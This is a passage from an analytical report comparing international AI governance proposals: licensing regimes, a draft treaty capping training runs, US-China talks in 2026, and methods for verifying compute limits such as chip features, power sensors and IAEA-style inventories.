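Belfield's agency would be harder to deceive. It could compare a government's account with readings from the data centres, and the chip registry might show that several thousand chips had left the factory and never reached a declared site. How well these checks would work is uncertain, since even inspections can miss what a state does not declare. Iraq built secret nuclear sites while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world learned their extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. A registry of Western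 chips would also omit chips that a country made for itself.

Neither design offers much verification between the United States and China. Trager and colleagues would let each government supervise its own companies. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. He hopes the allied project could later share some test results with China, or even accept inspections, under something like an arms control agreement.

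### Military AI

Trager and colleagues explicitly limit their proposal to civilian AI, by which they mean all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They wanted to start with civilian AI because private companies led the field, governments were already discussing rules for those companies, and arms control is slow and often fails. They hoped that civilian standards would eventually influence military systems, which use much of the same technology.

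The exclusion may have been necessary to get any state to join. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* had already predicted that states would be reluctant to give an international body authority over weaponised AI. But the exclusion leaves a large gap, because the definition depends on who controls a project and for what purpose, and a government can change both. It could move its most advanced training into a defence programme without altering the model or the data centre, and its certificate would remain valid.

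National law has the same gap, so an auditor would not find it filled there. The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports comparable exemptions across the countries it covers. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so when no rule is public, outsiders cannot tell whether one exists.

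Belfield draws the line less explicitly. His domestic rules apply to companies, so they would largely exclude a government's own laboratory. The chip registry could in principle count military chips, but a defence ministry would be reluctant to let foreigners see where they were. The allied project also has a military side. When discussing who should get access, Belfield compares it to the F-35 programme, which gives the United States the greatest defence benefit.

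### Whether access to chips still persuades

The incentive Belfield proposes depends on a few countries controlling the supply of advanced chips, and in 2024 he had good evidence that they did. The nuclear goods on international control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making advanced chips rely on a single company, always in the United States or a place allied with it. He judged that there was little smuggling and that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply.

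Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. Belfield estimates that a frontier data centre for the generation of GPT-5 cost at least $1 billion, so smuggling on this scale weakens export controls but does not defeat them. Gomes also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China about 15%.

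The Chinese model R1 is a harder case for Belfield's proposal. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 under severe export restrictions and said it rivalled the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. Its weights were open, and smaller open-weight models run on ordinary servers. If Tarsia only wanted AI for its hospitals and tax office, it might decide it could do without the certificate.

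China could make the offer more attractive. It already promotes open models and its own cooperation organisation, and if its manufacturers began exporting good enough chips in large numbers, an uncertified country could buy from them without passing any law. A second supplier that set fewer conditions would be enough to let a government bargain, even before the agreement had entirely lost its monopoly.

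Resentment could also push countries that way. Belfield concedes that the agreement might look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does to some critics, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object. Hatz discusses a similar plan, "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and jointly deny chips to non-members, and reports the criticism that clubs of advanced states tend to entrench global inequality. The usual answer to this criticism is to share the benefits. Belfield includes this among his agency's tasks but describes it far less precisely than the restrictions.

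The threat of withholding chips would be least effective against the United States, which designs the leading ones. Its allies control some essential parts of the supply chain, including Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, but Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies would defy the country they rely on for defence. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose might work better against the United States, because American companies want to sell abroad. But European and Asian governments would have to be willing to turn away the best models on the market.

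### Where weight security falls

None of the designs has a separate body for protecting model weights. Ho and colleagues treat security mostly as an obstacle to the other functions. The Safety Project needs access that companies may refuse for fear of theft, and the Collaborative would have to guard its own models closely while spreading their benefits. However, Ho and colleagues list protection against theft among the measures that responsible developers should take, so the governance organisation could include it in its standards.

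Trager and colleagues make security a condition of the national licence. A company would have to show that its systems were secure, a data centre would need strong defences, and the regulator could require measures against unauthorised copying of model weights. The international organisation would check that the country had and enforced such rules. Its staff would not normally need to see a company's defences, which is an advantage because a detailed account of them would help a thief.

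Belfield goes further, because he thinks companies cannot provide enough security alone. He uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024, he wrote, no company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Levels four and five are for defending against attacks by states, and companies would need help from their governments' intelligence services to reach them. Staff might have to accept intrusive vetting, work in windowless rooms and leave their phones outside. He expected few companies to do this voluntarily while their competitors did not.

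Belfield's agency would help harmonise these security standards across countries, but the strongest protection would come from the allied project. The project's computers would be in the United States, and American security services would control the buildings, networks and vetting. Belfield still ranks it below a purely national project for security, because each additional partner adds people who might be spies. He mentions Klaus Fuchs, the British citizen who passed secrets from the wartime atomic bomb programme to the Soviet Union.

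## Treaties that ban or cap large training runs

Trager et al. and Belfield would let frontier training continue under licence. More drastic proposals would stop it by treaty until researchers know how to build more capable AI safely. Because a government might cheat for its own benefit, these proposals rely less on national regulators and more on foreign inspectors.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is a complete draft treaty of 15 articles, with commentary on nearly every one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They write that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that the numbers in the draft are best guesses.

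Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could “plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity”. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so Scher and colleagues also count any unauthorised development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors could then check compliance by measuring things such as chips and arithmetic operations.

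The halt could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include years of proven success in alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods work. People could keep using existing models during the halt.

### Who decides, inspects and punishes

The parties would form a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body. The Technical Body registers chips, coordinates inspections, classifies research and proposes changes to the limits. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's actions. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

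The Technical Body would coordinate continuous monitoring of the parties' declared data centres. For medium-sized training runs, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing, whichever country it took place in. The two powers would also use their own intelligence services to check compliance, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both.

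The article requires approval for medium-sized runs, although the commentary describes them as needing only a report. The shorter version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in 2026 also requires approval. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a model much smaller than today's best, after the company had disclosed its code and data. Trager and colleagues wanted national regulators to act as a firewall against this kind of exposure. Scher and colleagues would log access to the data and forbid inspectors to take any away, but they accept that verification might leak sensitive information.

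A party that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the Council called for the inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.

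These procedures are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory, and could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the two founders would therefore depend mainly on the monitoring of declared sites and on espionage to check each other's compliance.

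The treaty also depends on the threat of force. Under Article XII, a party may take “Protective Actions” as a last resort against anyone developing superintelligence, including states that never joined. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A party needs no prior approval, but the Council reviews each action afterwards. As precedents, the commentary cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A state may withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and may still be subject to Protective Actions.

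The draft justifies pre-emptive attacks by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers dispute that the right covers attacks of this kind. The threat of attack might deter a small country with one large data centre. It is much less credible between the United States and China, because each would have to bomb a nuclear power.

Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the United States and the agency.

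### The limits and how they fit together

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the approval described above, and smaller runs would need none. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a lower cap of 10^23. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and the post-training cap would stop their owners from greatly improving them.

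Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would also have to be in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban starts well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Belfield's rules would begin only at 10^26. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and improving training methods will let the same number of operations produce a better model in future. They point out that treaties have set limits below existing levels before. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships.

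The hardware limit reinforces the training limits by making large runs slow. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of this speed, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, they take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues assume the cheater is more efficient. Chips work about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and a skilled operator might achieve 50% of full speed. The table gives the resulting times from the draft's appendix for chip groups of different sizes.

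| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Under either set of assumptions, the owner of 16 undeclared chips could enter the monitored range within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level, by which time the chips might be out of date. The limit therefore spares nearly all private individuals and makes a forbidden run on permitted hardware impractical. The draft requires continuous monitoring because a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach the banned level within hours, as the last row shows, and monthly inspections would be of little use.

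The post-training cap is easier to break. Sixteen chips would reach the cap of 10^23 operations in 73 days under the draft's assumptions, or in about six months under the slower assumptions. Someone could download a powerful open-weight model, train it further in an office and exceed the cap without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

A stricter hardware limit would leave less room for this but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A hidden group of 50 chips would break the treaty from the day its owner assembled it, and a training run on those chips could reach the 10^24 limit in about eight months.

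If inspectors missed a run somewhat above the low limit, that would not be a disaster in itself, because with 2025 methods the run would produce a weaker model than those anyone can already download. This margin for missed violations shrinks whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train models.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that trend continues, a cap on operations alone would soon permit models it was meant to prevent.

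The restrictions cover five kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- ways to spread training over many sites, or otherwise evade the limits;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the Technical Body would classify each restricted topic as banned or controlled. Governments would have to monitor work on controlled topics and let the division review it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not improve AI's general abilities. The precedent is American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it.

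Each government would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them which research is banned, and punish those who do it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble banned ones. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

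That argument works well for today's frontier companies but poorly for everyone else who might discover something useful. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the draft itself estimates that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A large cluster is hard to hide, but a new training method may need only a few people and ordinary computers, and it can be written on a page and sent anywhere. If a researcher denies having worked on such a method, an inspector has no stock of material to count to check the claim. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a different approach to AI could be hard to detect.

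One proposed indirect check would restrict training runs in the monitored range to techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would have evidence that someone had done restricted research. The check works only if the cheater uses the discovery at a declared site.

A newer difficulty is that AI now does research. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would also have to control what people use them for, which is far harder to check. If Amodei's account of AI's recent speed-up is right, this warning already applies. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was running only permitted models and still miss that those models were doing banned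 research, and interviewing human researchers would not help much either.

### Little testing and no protection for existing weights

Safety testing has a minor role in the draft. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may require evaluations of models that parties have trained within the limits, mainly to find out whether the limits are still low enough. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the Technical Body can also order a pause in a training run or a whole class of runs. It may allow exceptions for medical systems, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe, even above 10^24 operations.

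Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but like Belfield they settle for limiting the size of the training run, which developers know in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic want tests to decide whether a company may release or keep developing a model. The proposed treaties would first base the decision on the number of operations used in training, then use tests to help correct it.

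No article requires anyone to protect the weights of existing models. The commentary says that many are already public and that stopping people from using them is not feasible. This is true of open-weight models, but the leading American companies have not released the weights of their most capable models. A thief who copied one of these models would gain capabilities that the treaty forbids anyone to create, and could then remove its safeguards with a training run far below 10^22 operations, which needs no permission. An appendix recommends better security for AI projects to keep models from terrorists and rogue states, but as a step governments could take now, not as a treaty obligation.

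The draft would even create a new target for theft, because the Technical Body could ask for copies of models at any stage of a monitored training run, including the finished version. The body would have to maintain "robust security practices", and Article XIII would bar parties from accessing models they did not train. Yet Article X would require the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. Negotiators would need to settle which article prevails before any company handed over its weights.

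The draft treaty deals mostly with verification because it forbids frontier models altogether, so the main question is whether someone is building one in secret. A regulator that permitted them on conditions would also have models to test and companies to advise. Neither the United States nor China would stop building them on the other's word. Scher and colleagues also think a single failure of a treaty against superintelligence could be fatal, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely considered a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it.

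### A Narrow Path

ControlAI, a London campaign group, published an earlier plan for a halt, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. The plan's first measures aim to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It then divides the international work among separate bodies. An International AI Safety Commission would set and supervise limits, a Global Unit for AI Research and Development would pool members' expertise, and an International AI Tribunal would handle disputes.

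Smaller states might trust the tribunal more than the Executive Council proposed by Scher and colleagues, on which the United States and China would judge complaints about themselves. But a tribunal can only rule that a great power has broken the treaty, and other governments would still have to make that power comply. The United States and China might also refuse to join a treaty that let independent judges rule against them.

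A joint research unit would benefit members and keep research going during the halt. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project only as a possible condition for ending the halt they propose. If the joint unit built models more capable than anyone else's, it would face the same risk of spies among its partners as Belfield's allied project. Protecting its model weights would then be an international task from the start, and the commission could not treat the unit like any other laboratory it inspects.

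### Objections to a halt

Critics can fairly say that such a treaty gives too much power to governments, and to two governments in particular. The draft lets officials monitor data centres and track scientists. States outside the Executive Council would have almost no say. The Council could amend the treaty by its own consensus, so a country that joined could be bound by rules it had never accepted.

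Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, and narrow mandates and transparency could limit the new powers. The argument is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see definite drawbacks and a speculative benefit. It also doesn't address the position of countries like Brazil or India, which would exchange dependence on a few American companies for dependence on the American and Chinese governments.

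Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. They respond that people would keep today's models and could still develop specialised ones. How much of AI's benefit that preserves depends on how much comes from specialised systems rather than general ones. A better system for reading X-rays could go ahead, but a general model that might discover new drugs, write software and teach could not. They accept that a shorter pause, of perhaps five years, might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough. Governments could end a long halt early.

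Scher and colleagues set their thresholds confidently, but they worry about evasion. They say the agreement could fail because of secret projects run by member states, or because of states outside it. Leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government might also break the treaty openly, and it could then move fast because the draft lets existing chips keep running. Destroying the chips and the chip factories might delay such a government by a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of current AI. Scher and colleagues chose the version they thought governments might accept, and they hope that monitoring and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

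The most obvious objection to the treaty is that no government wants it. Its proponents agree, but they believe leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable in any other field. But leaders have already heard such warnings from AI companies, and Trump called the warnings a hoax. A leader who accepts the 10% figure may also conclude that the safest course is to stay ahead of rival countries.

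Their more practical reply is to proceed in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI that rules out certain uses. They would then set up secure lines of communication, tell each other confidentially once a year about their most consequential systems and where their data centres are, and give notice of major training runs. Limits and inspections would come only after that. Arms control has often developed this way. The drawback is that staging takes time, and Scher and colleagues also argue that delay spreads chips more widely and makes secret facilities more likely. They judged their plan technically sufficient for 2025, and it may no longer be sufficient by the time governments are ready to adopt it.

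### Talks between the United States and China in 2026

The two governments took a few steps that resemble the early stages of this plan. Lawrence and Nitzberg reported on 21 September that a proposed US-China AI hotline was awaiting Trump's decision (*Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington for a two-day summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

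The governments announced more modest steps as the visit ended. According to nearly identical statements from both capitals, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they had established a dialogue to “exchange views on risks and benefits” and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the wording does not mean that the talks concern superintelligence as Scher and colleagues define it. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

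In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a US-China dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods belong to the safety function and could help the two countries agree on what counts as dangerous. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

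Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither account mentions a limit on training, a right to inspect or an exchange of information about data centres.

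Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips remained in dispute. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the restrictions and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

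The draft treaty would require nearly the opposite policy. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, as long as the Technical Body tracked them. That would give China a strong reason to accept inspectors, but the United States would have to give up its main way of slowing China down. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still unsettled.

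## How an agency would check compliance with limits

Checking compliance with a limit on AI usually begins with a company or government declaring what chips, sites and training runs it has. Inspectors then have to find out whether the declaration is correct and complete.

If a company declares that its chips only ran existing models for customers when half of them were training a new model, the declaration is incorrect. If a government accurately describes six data centres but leaves out a seventh, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

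Checking that a country's declaration is complete is harder than checking that it is accurate. Inspectors can visit a declared building, but to rule out undeclared ones they may have to search the whole country, and finding nothing proves little. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where the secret sites lay outside what the government had declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the correctness and completeness of an operator's declarations. To verify correctness, inspectors check that the declared models and outputs came from the work the operator described, and that the models pass any tests the agreement requires. To verify completeness, they check that the declarations cover all the work done at known data centres, since even a regularly inspected site could do undeclared work. They also check that nobody is hiding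 data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and looked for methods that would work against a government determined to cheat without exposing an honest government's secrets. They considered only large-scale computing (thousands of AI chips running for several months). They describe six "layers" of verification and think each could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully.

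| Layer | What it could detect | What it would expose to inspection | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work that differs from the declared job | Logs of each chip's activity | Some features are already common; versions that could withstand a hostile state need research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared job | Data passing between chips, which may include parts of the model | Existing chips could take them, but the devices and the analysis need development |
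| Analog sensors | Computing that the declared jobs do not explain | Power use, plus samples of code and data to run again | Existing sites could take them, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an employee knows about | Whatever the employee reports | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through inconsistent answers | What staff know about their work | Could start with little preparation |
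| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Whatever the agencies manage to collect | Already exists |

Chips would give the most detailed evidence. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Another, Confidential Computing, seals a job off from the machine's owner and can produce a signed record of what ran. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust records from an American-designed chip, and vice versa.

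Companies train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results. A tap, which is a device on the cables, can compare this traffic with the job the company declared. The strongest versions of these taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Inspectors can use sensor readings to audit the jobs a data centre declares. Suppose power readings suggest the data centre did 100 units of computing in a month. Inspectors choose random pieces of the declared jobs and run them again on a small set of computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the jobs were real, and the inspectors can add up how much computing the jobs needed. If the total is only 70 units, the operator has to explain the other 30. A dishonest operator might declare a needlessly slow version of a job to account for the difference. An honest operator can also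 fail the test, because the same calculation may give slightly different results on another machine.

The clearest timeline is for meters built into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that these would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Taps and sensors could be ready sooner because they wouldn't require replacing the chips, but engineers must first design the devices, make them hard to tamper with and show that the analysis works. Baker and colleagues expect both the chip features and the external devices to remain open to evasion until then.

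For the next few years, an agency would depend mostly on people. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but they fail if everyone involved is loyal or lies well. Intelligence services can gather evidence without the other side's consent, but they often cannot show it to third parties without exposing a source.

Using several checks helps if their weaknesses differ. If three independent checks each miss a violation half the time, all three miss it only one time in eight. But whistleblowing and interviews are not very independent, because a government can weaken both by staffing a secret site with a small, carefully chosen group.

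A tap or meter also provides no information about a building inspectors don't know about. They might learn of it from intelligence or staff, and infrared satellite images could help by showing the heat from an undeclared data centre. These methods work much better for large sites than for small ones.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification can do harm. A government could misuse better lie detection against its own citizens, and a chip feature that reports violations might also let someone switch the chip off from abroad. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

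### Tests that answer only yes or no

Few companies would willingly let foreign inspectors read their chip logs or network traffic, because these could reveal how they build their models. A machine could check the records instead and give the inspectors only the result. Both sides would examine the machine and its program beforehand and guard the machine together. The program might check whether a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations and output yes or no.

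A yes-or-no answer about whether a company stayed below the cap reveals at most one bit of information about its records, however long they are. A yes does not show whether the company was efficient or wasteful. An exact figure would reveal more, because rivals would learn from an unusually low one that a better training method existed.

This protection weakens as inspectors ask more questions. If each answer halves the range, inspectors could use ten answers to work out which of 1,024 possible values is correct. An agreement would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

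Inspectors also learn very little from a bare "no", which could result from cheating, a faulty sensor or a clerical mistake. The operator would have to reveal more to show which it was. The operator must also trust that the machine won't leak information, and the inspectors must trust that nobody has rigged it to return "yes". The things that Baker and colleagues say still need to be built include small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

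### Which IAEA tools carry over

The IAEA already combines many imperfect kinds of evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to assess a state's nuclear programme. They fall into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the streams, so to escape detection, a false report would have to agree with evidence that the state does not control.

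Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each tool, for model development and for compute. For each one, she asked how technically complex it would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing and able to introduce it, and whether introducing it could take less than a year or would take much longer. She worked out three of the tools in detail.

She rates a public database highest. The IAEA's Open Source Information System automatically gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. It refreshes twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the items. An AI version could collect model releases, patents, leaks and shipping data on chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

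Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly when the rules require only annual reports. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incidents, outside audits and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might persuade them to do so.

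She gives a low rating to itemised reporting, the tool closest to an inspection. Nuclear facilities send the IAEA a list of their material, with its type, quantity, form and location. An AI equivalent would list the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in each data centre, and the agency would keep it confidential. The difficulty is institutional, because no central body has the power to demand these lists.

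Krawec's ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, and the easiest to introduce provide the weakest evidence. A database of public information won't contain well-kept secrets, although it may help inspectors decide where to look. A voluntary report contains only what the company chose to disclose, so it can't verify compliance by itself.

Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material directly. These are the hardest to copy for AI, because model weights do not give off radiation that instruments can identify, as uranium and plutonium do. The tools Krawec finds most promising do not depend on such measurements.

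The IAEA's inventory method would only partly work for AI chips. The IAEA uses inventory lists to compare how much nuclear material a site should have with how much is there, and an AI agency could do the same with chips. If a site had 10,000 chips, received 2,000 and sold 500, inspectors should find 11,500. If they count 11,300, someone has to account for the missing 200. A full count of uranium is good evidence that the state has not turned any of it into a bomb. But chips remain after use, so all of them could still be present after a forbidden training run. A chip inventory therefore helps show that a declaration is complete, but inspectors need other evidence of how the chips were used.

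### What existing hardware can show

Ansari looks for that evidence in the hardware. He rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable today to still speculative. The tools a treaty would need most, such as meters in chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least mature.

The most readily available records are those that cloud companies already keep for billing and fraud detection. They show which chips a customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. These records can reveal a large training run by a customer, but they don't cover a company that trains in its own data centre or divides a job among several providers.

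Software can also sort computing jobs by their patterns of power, memory and network use. Ansari cites a test in which such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 jobs were secret training runs. A program that classified both secret training runs and legitimate jobs correctly 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of the secret runs and also flag about 50 legitimate jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well such programs work when the operator disguises a training run as something else.

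Electricity meters give less detailed information. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. A meter can show that a site is drawing this much power or far more, but not whether the site is training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring wrongly identifies other work as AI training.

A meter inside the chip would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record arithmetic operations and data traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them through the chip's control software. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would allow a set amount of computing and then need a new licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use only about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors,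 but nobody has a working prototype.

Ansari thinks treaty hardware should reveal tampering, as IAEA verification aims to do, but need not make tampering impossible. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, even though it does not prove a violation. He also warns that governments can introduce such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may be over by the time the hardware is developed.

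No major government has solved the problem of checking compliance even within its own borders. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above its own threshold. Both relied on figures the companies supplied.

### How a compute cap loosens

Even perfect evidence about operations would not show that a model was safe. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could verify compliance with a training limit exactly and still need a separate analysis of whether the limit addresses the danger.

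A fixed compute cap becomes less effective every year, because developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts different tests of AI on a single scale of capability and estimates that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer at the cap can achieve after one year what would have taken six times as many operations when the cap began, and after two years what would have taken 36 times as many. The table applies this rate to a cap of 10^25 operations.

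| Years since the cap began | Operations that the original methods would need to match a run at the cap | Cap that would keep capability roughly constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The rate of improvement is uncertain. Scher and colleagues used a threefold improvement each year in their draft treaty, which would be ninefold after two years.

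An agency could lower the cap every year, as the last column shows, but its inspectors would then have to look for smaller training runs. A run that needs 36,000 chips today would need only 1,000 after two years at the sixfold rate. Inspectors could probably find a 36,000-chip site from its power supply, but they might well miss a 1,000-chip site.

Some frontier models may already take less computation to train than a proposed threshold for regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Belfield had proposed that figure in 2024 as the point where regulation should begin.

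Some progress also comes from outside the stage of training that the thresholds were designed for. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model does more computing on each question before it answers. A cap on training does not limit that computing.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limiting the result of training instead of the computing used for it. In it, Altman and Brockman gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their call for “evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people”. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show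 that it had adequate protections. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

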